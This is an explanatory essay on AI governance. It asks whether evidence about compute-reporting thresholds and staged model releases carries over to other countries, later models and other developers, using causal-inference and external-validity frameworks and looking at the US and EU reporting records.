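# Does evidence about AI governance tools transfer to other settings?

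## Compute reporting, staged release and the question of transfer

Advanced AI governance consists of the laws, company policies and informal practices that shape how developers build the most capable AI models and who can use them. Most of it is recent, and much of it exists only as proposals. Two tools, compute reporting and staged release, have been tried in practice. Compute reporting is a duty to tell a government about large training runs, the models they produce or the computing clusters that could run them. The United States and the European Union have both written it into official rules since 2023. Staged release means making a model available in steps, by size, function or group of users, so that each step can inform the next. Companies have done this on and off since 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four stages.

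A trial of a governance tool takes place in one setting, with particular firms and the models of the day. People who want to learn from it usually want to apply the result to another country, another firm or a newer model. Transfer means using a result from the first situation (the study setting) to predict what the tool will do in the second (the target setting). Social scientists use the term external validity for the extent to which a result holds outside the study. A legislature drafting a reporting law today can look up what happened in Washington and Brussels, but it may not see the same results at home.

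### Training compute and thresholds

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts as it works through data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this process takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP per second is a different unit, which measures a computer's speed.

Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore take roughly 53,000 of these chips a week at their rated speed, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take roughly 530,000. Real chips fall short of their rated speed, and real runs last longer than a week. Heim and Koessler estimate that the smaller run would cost about $7 million and the larger about $70 million, counting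 only chip rental for the final run, at a price they call rather optimistic.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The US threshold, set in an executive order of October 2023, was 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10^25. Compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing how the model works. It also loosely tracks risk, since more compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Because none of these links is tight, Heim and Koessler would use a threshold only as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and would base most safeguards on tests of the model itself.

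### How each tool is meant to reduce harm

The chain for compute reporting starts when a developer plans or carries out a training run above the threshold. Under a rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in the Federal Register (2024), the firm would notify the Bureau each quarter of any such run planned for the next six months. The Bureau would reply with questions, including how the firm protects the model's parameters from theft and what its safety tests found, and the firm would have 30 days to answer. If officials understand the answers, the government learns something new and can act on it, for instance by making sure that safeguards against theft are in place or by preparing defences against a dangerous capability that the tests revealed. Harm then falls if the action prevents something that would otherwise have happened.

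Reporting can also work by a shorter route that requires no action from officials. The American order did not compel firms to carry out red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). But a firm that must report its red-teaming results will not want to report that it has none, and Heim and Koessler expected this pressure to be strong. The longer route, in which officials act on the reports, requires more of the state. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) want the receiving agency to be able to keep secrets, to understand what it reads, to have the authority and resources to respond, and to be independent enough to respond impartially. Such requirements are support factors, conditions that must be present for a policy to have its effect.

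In a staged release, the developer first publishes a weaker version of the model or lets a small group use the full one. The developer and outside researchers then study what people do with the model and where it fails. In response, the developer may retrain the model, add a filter or withdraw it, and the people whom misuse would hurt may repair their own weak points. The developer then widens access and the cycle starts again. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, gave two reasons for staging the release of GPT-2: findings from the smaller versions would inform decisions about the larger ones, and the public would have time to adapt.

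Correction is easiest while the model runs only on the developer's machines, because the developer can then update or shut down every copy. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives this as a reason to start with hosted access. What developers can observe during a staged release depends on who the early users are. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warned that a staged release may not reveal every use, and suggested that a neutral third party choose the early users. Each stage must also last long enough for research. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), substantial research on a model's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years, but the parameters of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its hosted release.

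In 2026 the common form of staged release is restricted access, in which only vetted users receive the model or its most dangerous functions. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws to companies that maintain critical software, so that they could fix those flaws first. In the meantime, Anthropic planned to refine its safeguards on a less dangerous model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) restricts access to a single model by function, opening advanced cybersecurity work first to a small group of testers and later to a wider set of defenders. Both plans give defenders extra time. How much depends on the replication lag, which is how long it takes after a model appears for others to obtain similar capability without its developer. If the lag is three months, a defender who needs six months to repair a system gains little.

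### Four outcomes

Someone who says that one of these tools "worked" may mean any of four things.

| Outcome | Compute reporting | Staged release |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Firms above the threshold file complete reports on time | The developer keeps to its announced stages |
| Information gained | Officials learn something true and new about a model | The developer or outside testers discover uses or faults they had not foreseen |
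| Changed conduct | Firms test or protect their models more; officials intervene | The developer repairs or holds back the model; defenders fix their systems |
| Reduced harm | Fewer or milder accidents and attacks than there would have been without the duty | Fewer or milder accidents and attacks than an immediate full release would have brought |

Compliance, information and conduct are process outcomes. Reduced harm is the safety outcome, and it is the reason for having the tool.

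Good evidence that firms file the required reports doesn't show that reporting prevents harm. A report may contain only what the firm had already published. Officials may misread it, or read it correctly and lack the power to respond. The dangerous model may come from a developer below the reporting threshold, who never had to file. If a filing yields new information four times in five, new information changes someone's conduct four times in five, and the changed conduct prevents harm four times in five, then even with perfect compliance, a filing would prevent harm only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51), and four in five is a generous guess for each step.

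A developer may also shrink a training run to stay under the reporting threshold, in which case its conduct has changed, perhaps for the better, but the developer will not appear in any filing.

Much of the research on AI policy covers the top row of the table or steps that come before it. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, score what national policies provide on paper and do not count a documented commitment as proof of compliance or of benefit to society. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) observes that studies of implementation have largely looked at one kind of output or one stage at a time. Such studies cannot show whether one stage led to the next, which is a problem for evaluating tools that are supposed to work through a sequence.

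### Four kinds of transfer

A result can travel in several directions, and different things change on the way:

- To another jurisdiction: using the American experience of compute reporting to predict what the same duty would do in India.
- To later models: using the release of a text generator in 2019 to plan the release of a model that can break into computers in 2026.
- To other kinds of developer: applying what a company learned with a model on its own servers to a company that publishes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.
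- From a voluntary practice to a legal duty: expecting a law that compels every firm to stage its releases to do what staging did for the firms that chose it.

A governance tool may differ between countries even when it goes by the same name. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) compares the two best-known thresholds. The EU's is one-tenth of the American one and carries heavier duties, including model evaluations, whereas the American order asked firms to notify the government and report on security and testing. Prabhakar and colleagues also point out that a government with its own computing capacity can support independent testing directly, while one that relies on imported hardware and foreign cloud providers works under other constraints.

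The task grows as more models cross the compute thresholds. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite estimates that about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two were above 10^26. They forecast, with 90 percent confidence, that 103 to 306 models will be above the lower threshold by the end of 2028 and 45 to 148 above the higher one. An office's success in reading everything about two models is therefore weak evidence of how it would cope with eighty.

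Developers of open-weight models can stage a release to a limited extent. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes how such a company might run a beta test, or let customers adapt the model through a hosted service, before it publishes the parameters. This takes resources that small developers may lack, and after publication the developer can no longer recall the copies. Even companies that seem similar stage releases differently. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI planned to open its cybersecurity tools to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams that passed verification checks, while Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access to its comparable model, so a finding about one programme is at best weak evidence about the other.

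It is harder to judge whether evidence from voluntary measures transfers to mandatory ones, because a legal requirement changes both which firms take part and what incentives they face, with opposing effects. Firms that volunteer for a precaution were probably already more careful than average, so their results may make it look more effective than it is. A law also covers reluctant firms, which have reason to do the minimum, but it adds penalties and a regulator who can question them. Voluntary and mandatory measures can also overlap in practice. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes a voluntary code of practice that companies may use to show that they meet binding duties.

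Real decisions often depend on evidence transferring in several ways at once. A European government that cited GPT-2 in support of a law requiring staged release for today's models would be applying evidence about a voluntary practice to a legal duty, to another jurisdiction and to later models.

### Why evidence is scarce

Most of the standard methods policy researchers use to learn whether a rule works need many cases, and here there are very few. In its September 2024 reporting proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above its thresholds, according to the Federal Register. With so few firms, researchers can mistake one company's habits for the effect of a law.

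Both rules have also had little time to work. The executive order behind the American threshold dates from October 2023, and the next administration revoked it in January 2025. The corresponding EU duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission lists its threshold as under review. Slow effects, such as a change in how engineers treat safety tests, may take longer to appear.

Outsiders cannot see most of what the tools produce. The proposed American rule would have kept all submissions confidential because they would contain trade secrets and security details. Restricted access also limits what outsiders can learn. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to name the organisations in its first group of testers for Astra. Regulators and the companies they regulate hold most of the evidence, and both have a stake in the results.

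Both tools also aim partly to prevent events, such as a crippling cyberattack, that would be rare even without regulation. Suppose such an event occurs on average once in 20 years, and a tool halves the rate. The probability of two years without an event would be about 95 percent with the tool and about 90 percent without it, so two such years would provide almost no evidence about whether the tool helped. Smaller warning signs could provide more evidence, but the AI Incident Database, which held more than 2,000 reports when Kolt and colleagues described it in 2024, covered only tangible harms from deployed systems and left out near misses. Monitoring for misuse is also incomplete. During the GPT-2 release, OpenAI could detect amateurs' discussions on public forums, but Solaiman and colleagues conceded that this monitoring could not rule out work by states or sophisticated criminals.

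Finally, there is no untreated comparison group. A threshold applies to every developer above it, and the developers below it are smaller and build weaker models, so a difference between the two groups need not come from the law. The standard remedy is to compare firms just above the threshold with firms just below it, but this requires more than a handful of firms and fails if they can choose which side to be on. The problem is worse for staged release, because a developer releases a given model only once and nobody can observe what would have happened if it had been released in full on the first day.

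## When a result from one setting supports a prediction about another

Even a perfect comparison group would not show whether a result transfers to another setting. Suppose a government imposed compute reporting on a random half of all large AI developers and then saw fewer accidents in that half. It would have learned that reporting prevented some accidents among those firms in those years. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues in *Predicting ‘It Will Work for Us’* that an ideal study of this kind strictly shows only that the treatment, as the researchers gave it, caused the outcome in some members of the group they studied. She calls this an "it-works-somewhere" claim. A legislature in another country needs to know whether the policy will work there, when its own officials carry it out.

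Cartwright (2013), in *Knowing what we are talking about*, asks for evidence of two further facts before a result from one setting can support a prediction about another, neither of which the original study establishes. First, the policy must be able to play the same causal role in both settings, meaning roughly that it can contribute to the outcome by the same route. Second, a complete set of support factors must be present for at least some individuals in the target setting.

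### Causal roles and support factors

Cartwright developed this argument in a book with Jeremy Hardie. *Evidence alone is not enough* (Hardie and Cartwright, 2012) illustrates the need for support factors with the example of class sizes. In randomised trials in Tennessee, smaller classes raised reading scores. California then cut class sizes almost in half across the whole state within about a year, and scores barely moved. The state suddenly needed twice as many teachers and classrooms, so schools hired less experienced teachers and took rooms from other activities that had also helped children learn. According to a review of the book on the World Bank's blog, Tennessee had tried the policy only in schools with spare rooms and no shortage of qualified teachers.

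Hardie and Cartwright write that smaller classes in California never realised their potential. In her own paper, Cartwright reports a slightly different account, in which small classes did help pupils but worse teaching and poorer rooms lowered scores by about as much. On that account, scores would have fallen if the state had hired the same teachers without shrinking the classes. The difference matters to anyone thinking of dropping a policy that seems to have failed. If accidents don't fall after a country adopts compute reporting, the reports may have been useless, or they may have prevented some accidents while others happened because engineers were processing filings instead of testing models.

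The case about causal roles is a child nutrition programme in rural Tamil Nadu, in southern India, that gave pregnant and nursing mothers extra food and taught them to eat more during pregnancy. An evaluation found that malnutrition and stunting fell significantly. The World Bank then funded a copy in rural Bangladesh. According to Martin Williams's *External Validity and Policy Adaptation* (2018), the mothers there learned what the programme taught, but malnutrition did not change. Mothers in rural Tamil Nadu usually did the shopping and decided who ate what. In rural Bangladesh, men did the shopping and mothers-in-law divided the food, and most of the extra food went to other family members.

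Hardie and Cartwright trace this failure to a description that was too concrete. The programme in Tamil Nadu gave food and advice to mothers, but it worked because mothers there were in charge of the household's food. Hardie and Cartwright call moving to this more general description, "the person in charge of the household's food", vertical search. Horizontal search means looking for everything else that has to be in place, such as teachers and rooms.

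Vertical search applies readily to compute reporting. A country that copied the American proposal word for word would have its commerce ministry receive the filings. If a different body employs the engineers and has the power to intervene, the commerce ministry would be like the Bangladeshi mother, well informed but unable to do much. The country should instead copy the more general rule that reports go to the office that can read them and act on them.

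How a policy works also determines which support factors it needs. Hardie and Cartwright's example is cameras in car parks. If cameras reduce theft by deterring thieves, they should be visible, and the footage need not stand up in court. If they work by letting the police catch thieves in the act, they should be hidden, and there must be enough officers nearby. Compute reporting may also work in either of two ways. It may embarrass firms that have no safety tests to report, which works only if they care what officials think of them. Or officials may act on the filings, which requires engineers and legal powers. Evidence that reporting worked somewhere is hard to use until someone establishes which mechanism was responsible.

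If Cartwright's two conditions are met, we can predict only that the policy will help somebody in the target setting. To predict an effect of the same size, Cartwright's *Evidence* also requires the same causal role and the same average level of the helping factors, since she argues that a match would otherwise be luck. Even the direction of an effect can change. Woolcock's *Will It Work Here?* describes a Brazilian scheme that made it simpler for small businesses to register. It had gone reasonably well in cities, so the state of Minas Gerais extended it to rural districts, where it reduced registrations. Villagers seem to have distrusted the state so deeply that a campaign promoting registration confirmed their suspicions. AI developers who expect officials to leak their filings could react similarly to a reporting duty.

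### The case against similarity

Hardie and Cartwright reject the usual advice to transfer a result only to places similar enough to the study setting, partly because nobody can say which similarities count. One of their examples is Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment in which poor families moved to better-off neighbourhoods. Its researchers warned that the results strictly applied only to people living in high-rise public housing in the mid-1990s who were interested in moving and organised enough to apply, and that others should extrapolate only to similar families with similar homes and motives. According to the World Bank review, Hardie and Cartwright reply that a study with such narrow application may not have been worth doing, and that it is unclear why the researchers listed these characteristics and not others.

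Cartwright's more basic objection is that an analyst cannot check whether the target setting is similar in the relevant respects without knowing what else causes the outcome. People run randomised trials because they do not know this. Randomisation balances the unknown causes between the two groups in the study, but it cannot balance them between the study and another setting.

Choosing a target group that resembles the study group can also be wasteful. The average effect is taken over people who gained a lot and people who gained nothing or lost. A sensible official would give the policy mostly to those who gain, so the target group would deliberately differ from the study group.

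For AI governance, the similarity test would exclude nearly all evidence, since each new model differs from the last by design. It would also accept some evidence it should reject. Two countries might have the same income, legal tradition and number of developers, and differ only in whether the regulator can compel a firm to answer a question. A third country could seem very different and still have every support factor.

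Cartwright admits that her alternative is demanding too. In her view, only stable tendencies carry over between settings. A stable tendency is a contribution that a cause makes wherever it is present, even when other causes mask it. Researchers have well-studied methods for showing that something worked somewhere, but she writes that they have little explicit methodology for establishing a tendency. She thinks that doing so ultimately requires a theory. AI governance is far from having such a theory.

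### Mechanism mapping

Williams offers a procedure that officials can follow with the information they have. It rests on the claim that a policy's effect differs between two settings only if some difference between them affects a step in the policy's theory of change. A theory of change is the chain of steps from the money and staff a policy uses to its intended result. Any two settings differ in many ways, but most of the differences affect no step and can be ignored. "Setting" covers the place, the date, the people affected and the organisation in charge, so the procedure applies to later models and other developers as much as to other countries.

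A scheme's result can depend on who runs it. Woolcock describes a trial in which researchers randomly divided 192 Kenyan schools into three groups. A charity hired contract teachers in one group, the education ministry ran essentially the same project in another, and the third served as a control. The charity's schools did well, but the ministry's did worse than the controls.

The other danger is neglecting local knowledge. Williams opens his paper with the example of Zimbabwe, which introduced a new HIV treatment nationwide in 2015 based on many randomised trials and a World Health Organization recommendation. One of the drugs caused hallucinations and suicidal thoughts in people with a particular genetic variant. The variant is rare worldwide but common in Zimbabwe, and Zimbabwean scientists had already published on it.

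*External validity and policy adaptation* (Williams, 2017) sets out a five-step procedure for policymakers. The analyst writes out the policy's theory of change, lists the assumption behind each step of that theory, and compares each assumption with the facts of the target setting. Where they don't match, the analyst adapts the policy and then maps the adapted version in the same way.

The table applies the first three steps to compute reporting. The target is an invented country with no developer above the American threshold. Its firms mostly adapt open-weight models, and they rent chips from cloud companies abroad. Its digital ministry employs a few engineers.

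| Step in the theory of change | Assumption behind it | Does it hold in the invented country? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency has staff, money and legal authority | Someone there can understand a technical report | Barely; a few engineers could read a handful of filings |
| Developers report large training runs | The country's law reaches those developers | No; they are all abroad |
| The agency holds a true and complete report | It can check the figures against the chip supplier's records | No; foreign cloud companies hold the records |
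| Officials learn something new about a model | The report contains more than the firm has published | Unknown until the first filings arrive |
| The developer or the state acts on it | The state has some hold over the developer | Weak; the developer can leave a small market |
| Harm falls | The action comes in time, and nobody else supplies the same capability | Doubtful, if users can download a comparable model |

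A literal copy of the American duty would fail at the second row, because nobody would have to file. An obvious adaptation is to require any developer that sells access to a model in the country to give the ministry the reports it has already filed elsewhere. That would fix the second row for firms that want the market, but it assumes that a firm values a small market more than it fears a leak from a second agency. It also leaves out open-weight models, which people can download without buying anything. Williams's adapted programme for Bangladesh also adds new assumptions. It would teach husbands and mothers-in-law through home visits, which cost more, may need different staff and work only if families trust the visitors.

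Another drawback of adaptation is that the more the ministry changes the American design, the less the American evidence applies to its proposal. Williams regards this as a basic trade-off with no general solution, since strong evidence from elsewhere is a reason to copy and good local knowledge is a reason to adapt. The evidence on compute reporting is thin, so a country loses little evidential support by departing from the original design.

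Williams also acknowledges that the map relies on judgement and predicts at most a direction. It may not predict even that when several differences push in opposite directions. The invented ministry, for example, is small but would also receive far fewer filings than Washington.

Normally, the top row describes how a policy produced a measured effect, so the analyst can presume that every assumption held in the original setting. Compute reporting has no evaluation like the one of the Tamil Nadu nutrition programme. Its theory of change describes what legislators hope will happen, and one of the steps may fail everywhere. A "no" in the last column is still informative because it identifies a place where the chain would break, but a column full of "yes" would show only that the policy is as promising in the target setting as in the original.

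### The transport formula

Sometimes an analyst can go beyond a direction and calculate a number. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim studied when this is legitimate. The basic case in Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, is a medical trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment separately for each age group. New York's population is older, and nobody has run the trial there. If people of a given age respond alike in both cities, the analyst can take the results for each age group from Los Angeles and weight them by New York's ages:

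P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

The symbols have the following meanings.

- y is the outcome, such as recovery.
- x is the treatment, and do(x) means that someone imposes it, as in an experiment. Firms that choose to report may be careful firms anyway, so their record gives P(y | x), which can differ from P(y | do(x)).
- z is the group a case belongs to, here an age group.
- P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of the outcome in group z under the treatment, measured in the study setting.
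- P*(z) is the share of group z in the target. The asterisk marks the target throughout.
- Σ_z is an instruction to add up the products for all the groups.
- P*(y | do(x)) is the result, the predicted probability of the outcome in the target.

Here is an invented example from AI governance. A country makes developers report training runs above a compute threshold, and the rule "catches" a capable model if officials receive a report on it before release. It catches 95% of the capable models that developers make in one large training run. It catches 10% of those they make by other routes, such as improving an existing model. In the study country 80% of capable models come from one large run and 20% from other routes, so the rule catches

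0.95 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.76 + 0.02 = 0.78, or 78%.

In the target country only 30% come from one large run, and 70% come from other routes. The same rule would catch

0.95 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.285 + 0.07 = 0.355, or 35.5%.

A legislator who applied one country's overall catch rate to the other would expect more than twice the true rate. The rule catches each kind of model at the same rate in both countries, so the whole gap comes from the different mix of models.

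The formula works only if the results within each group carry over to the target. Pearl and Bareinboim show how this can fail by replacing age with language skill. Skill has no effect on how patients respond, but it is correlated with age, and New Yorkers with a given skill level may be older or younger than people in Los Angeles with the same level, so the results by skill do not carry over. The same can happen if an analyst groups AI models by developer size because it is easy to look up. Size predicts whether the rule catches a model only because it is correlated with whether the model comes from one large run. In the study country, 90% of large firms' models do, so the rule catches 86.5% of them (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10). In the target, only 40% do, so it catches 44%.

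An analyst cannot detect such a mistake from the data alone. Pearl and Bareinboim prove that the same observations can fit two causal explanations that require different formulas, so the analyst has to assume one. The analyst states it in a diagram, where arrows show causal influences and a mark shows each mechanism that might differ between the two settings. Leaving a mechanism unmarked assumes that it is the same in both. In the invented example, the analyst would mark the mix of routes but not the rates of 95% and 10%. An analyst who has no reason to think that the settings share any mechanism must mark every one, and then the study contributes nothing to the prediction.

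Marking where two settings may differ shows what someone is assuming. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because listing reasons a result might not transfer looks prudent, while stating the conditions under which it would transfer invites criticism. Cartwright doubts that these conditions are often met. She thinks stable probabilities are unreliable guides because they hold only when the causes of the outcome combine in the same way in both settings. The dispute is mostly about how often researchers can justify leaving out a mark, which assumes that the settings don't differ at that point. For compute reporting, the largest threat to that assumption is that firms can read the law and change their behavior in response.

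### When firms adapt

In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that a statistical relationship measured under one policy is an unreliable guide to the effects of another, because people change what they do when the policy changes. Economists call this the Lucas critique. A reporting rule, for example, may well change how developers build models.

Firms' reaction to the rule can change the result in two ways. Firms may still use one large run but keep it under the threshold, which lowers the 95% catch rate. If that rate falls to 60% in the invented example, the target country catches 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 25% of capable models. Firms may also switch from large runs to other routes, which changes the mix. If the share of capable models from one large run drops from 30% to 10% and the catch rates stay the same, the rule catches 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 18.5%. With both changes, it catches 15%, less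 than half of the 35.5% calculated with the formula.

A change in the mix is the easier of the two to handle. The simple formula uses P*(z), the mix that exists before the rule. Where the treatment affects the groups, Pearl and Bareinboim replace this with P*(z | do(x)), the mix that would exist under the rule. In their example, once a trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease, drug companies rush to sell products that lower it, which changes the link between the original drug and cholesterol. Researchers can still estimate the drug's effect on heart disease, under certain assumptions, if they observe the new situation and reweight, but a legislature that has not yet passed its law cannot make that observation.

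A change in the rates is worse, because the analyst meant to carry the rates over from the study. If the 95% has become 60% in the new setting, reweighting the 95% and the 10% will not reveal it.

Lucas proposed modelling what people want and what constrains them, instead of their past behaviour. For a compute threshold, that means estimating what a developer would spend to avoid the rule and what it would save by doing so. A developer has little reason to avoid a duty to send a short notice, but might find it worth avoiding a duty to commission outside tests and open itself to inspection. Catch rates measured under a light duty are therefore a poor guide to a heavy one, even at the same threshold and among the same firms. Rates from a rule's first months may also overstate how well the rule works, since firms have not yet had time to adjust.

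### The extrapolator's circle

Every method so far requires knowledge of the target. The philosopher Daniel Steel asked how much an analyst can know about the target before the original study becomes superfluous, a problem called the extrapolator's circle. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, illustrates it with a short causal chain. Suppose that in the study setting, X causes Z and Z causes Y. To find out whether X also causes Y in the target, the analyst would check that the same chain operates there. But an analyst who has established that X causes Z and Z causes Y in the target already has the answer and doesn't need the original study.

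Khosrowi argues that reweighting a result to predict the effect in another setting corrects only for differences in how common some characteristic is. Settings can also differ in how strongly that characteristic alters the effect, and in whether the causal connection exists at all. In his illustration, the effect of a treatment on a person is b + gW, where b is the treatment's own effect, W is the characteristic and g is how strongly W changes the effect. An analyst can look up W in the target setting, but has to assume that g is the same as in the original setting. It can even have the opposite sign. For example, extra teaching may help pupils get more out of school in one place, while in another their classmates mock them for needing it and their results suffer. To learn g in the target setting without assumptions, the analyst would have to run an experiment there, which would measure the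 effect directly and make reweighting unnecessary.

Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. The analyst works out the full causal chain in the study setting, then compares the two settings only at a bottleneck, a late stage through which every effect on the outcome must pass. If the cause's influence also reaches the bottleneck in the target setting, then earlier differences in the chain did not stop it, and the analyst need not examine them.

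Steel's main case is aflatoxin B1, a poison from mould that causes cancer in several animal species. People who had eaten it had more liver cancer, but many of them also carried hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Animal experiments had revealed the chemical steps from the poison to the tumour. On Steel's account, researchers compared humans and animals at the late step where a difference was likely and through which every effect had to pass, so they did not have to confirm each step in people. They found that the human body processes the poison in a similar way. Khosrowi notes that the philosopher Julian Reiss doubts whether even this case escapes the circle.

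### A future model as the target

Comparative process tracing suits the aflatoxin case because people had already eaten the poison and developed the cancer, and the question was whether the poison had caused it. Khosrowi calls this attributive extrapolation. Policymakers usually want predictive extrapolation, which estimates the effect of something that nobody in the target setting has done yet. His example is free bed nets against malaria. Nets work only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing. A region that has never had nets has no hung nets to count and no infections prevented by them, so the stage that researchers would need to compare does not exist.

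An analyst is in the same position with a future AI model. Suppose a company wants to predict whether restricted access will reduce harm from a model it will finish in two years. With today's models, restricted access is meant to let defenders find flaws early, so that software makers can write repairs, other organisations can install them, and fewer attacks succeed. Installation seems to be the bottleneck. After a past restricted release, an analyst could check whether organisations had installed the repairs. If hardly any had, something other than the release was responsible for any fall in attacks. For the future model, there are no flaws, repairs or attacks to examine yet.

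Some links do not depend on the new model, and the company can study those now. Khosrowi suggests testing the insecticide on mosquitoes caught in the region that will receive the nets. Similarly, the company could measure how long hospitals and water companies take to install a repair. That time may change, though, because an organisation that installs ten repairs a month on time may fall far behind when a stronger model uncovers the need for two hundred.

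The method needs a stage that every effect must pass, and a more capable model, unlike a mosquito, may open a route around it. For example, installed repairs block attacks on software but don't stop a model that can persuade an employee to hand over a password. A stage that one generation of models must pass may be avoidable for the next, and nobody can rule this out without knowing what the new model can do, which brings back the circle.

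The argument that a developer's last model is a good enough stand-in for its next one seems most plausible for small steps between models and for the parts of the chain that run through people and institutions. Khosrowi allows that well-understood past interventions in the same target can help, but only if we assume that the same mechanism governs the new intervention, and that assumption is no easier to support. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, describes many difficulties in research on large language models as questions about the limits of extrapolation.

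A company can also gather evidence during the first stage of a staged release, when real users get the new model. By Khosrowi's standard, this does not avoid the circle, because an experiment in the target makes the older evidence redundant. That is not a problem for a company, which wants a good prediction whatever its source. A bigger concern is that generalizing from the first users to everyone else is also a transfer, from people the company has vetted to people it has not.

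Before any release, researchers can still ask people what they would do. Khosrowi recommends qualitative evidence such as interviews and local expertise, because people can often say. Villagers who would fish with the nets may say so. Developers could describe how they would respond to a reporting threshold, and hospital engineers how they would cope with a large number of repairs. Khosrowi warns that people overrate their own diligence and sometimes have reason to mislead, and he suggests asking several sources and having people report on others' behaviour instead of their own. The warning applies with some force when a regulator asks a developer whether it would evade the rule.

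## What compute reporting has produced in the United States and Europe

Some developers have already been subject to a reporting duty, so they no longer have to guess how they would respond to one. The US federal government, the European Union and California have each put such a duty into force, and New York and Illinois have passed laws whose main duties start later. Each duty produces an administrative record of the notices, reports, questions and penalties that accumulate as an agency applies the rule. This record can show whether firms filed, but it shows what officials learned only if someone publishes the contents, and the American rules keep most of the contents confidential.

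### The federal order of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing or planning to develop the most powerful general models. The order needed no new law because it relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony to find out whether American industry can support the national defence.

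The legal basis affected what the reports were for. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency in charge, argued in its Federal Register proposal that the government needed to know about dangerous capabilities and weak security. The bureau also wanted to know how many firms were building such models, so that the government could decide whether to stimulate their development. A firm has some reason to exaggerate its model's power if it hopes for defence contracts and to play it down if it fears restrictions, so officials would have had to read the answers with both motives in mind.

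A company had to report training runs above 10^26 operations and any computing cluster it owned that had a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and fast enough links between its machines. At 10^20 operations per second, a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations, so the cluster rule covered anyone with the hardware to cross the training threshold quickly.

On 26 January 2024, the Bureau sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified, and the White House announced within days that developers now had to share their safety test results. Nine months later, the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) reported that companies had told the department about the results of their red-team tests, their plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they owned.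 The statement does not give the number of companies, models or filings, and it does not mention anything officials learned from the filings.

The Bureau's estimate of zero to 15 companies is still the closest thing to a count. The Bureau added that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the training threshold. If so, most of the red-team results that Commerce received probably concerned models below the threshold or unreleased models. The survey may therefore have covered more models than the threshold alone would, and a country that copied only the threshold might receive less information.

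The September proposal would have replaced the single survey with quarterly reporting. Firms would have had 14 days to resubmit incomplete answers and seven days to answer follow-up questions. A firm that stopped large training runs would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters. The Bureau estimated that compliance would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. With 15 firms, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The public could comment until 11 October 2024, about three months before the order was revoked.

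This is modest evidence of compliance. The claim that some firms filed comes from a department that was celebrating its own work. It is unclear from the statement whether all of them filed, on time and in full. It is hard to learn more because the Defense Production Act forbids publication of the answers unless the president finds that withholding them would harm the national defence. Even a total could be awkward to release when so few firms are involved.

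It is harder still to judge whether officials gained information from the reports. Commerce's AI Safety Institute had by then signed voluntary agreements with two leading developers and begun testing their models before release, so whatever the department knew at the end of 2024 could have come from either source. The voluntary agreements also outlasted the compulsory reports. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules and commitments, the institute's renamed successor has since added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

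Compulsion may have added more than it appears, because firms may volunteer more readily when they think they would otherwise be compelled. They can also leave a voluntary agreement when it becomes inconvenient.

Heim and Koessler had expected firms to test more once they had to report their tests. Checking this would require comparing each firm's testing before and after January 2024, but the Commerce statement describes only what firms reported afterwards. It also provides no evidence about harm.

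### The European notification duty

Europe's rules have lasted longer than the American order did. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from very capable models. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

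Article 52 of the Act gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will, so a notice can be due before training ends. Because the threshold creates only a presumption, the provider may argue in its notice that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

A European notice therefore concerns one model that has crossed the threshold or is certain to. Under the American proposal, a firm would have reported its plans for the next six months, which could change. The total number of notices in Europe would not be comparable to the total in the United States, even if someone published both.

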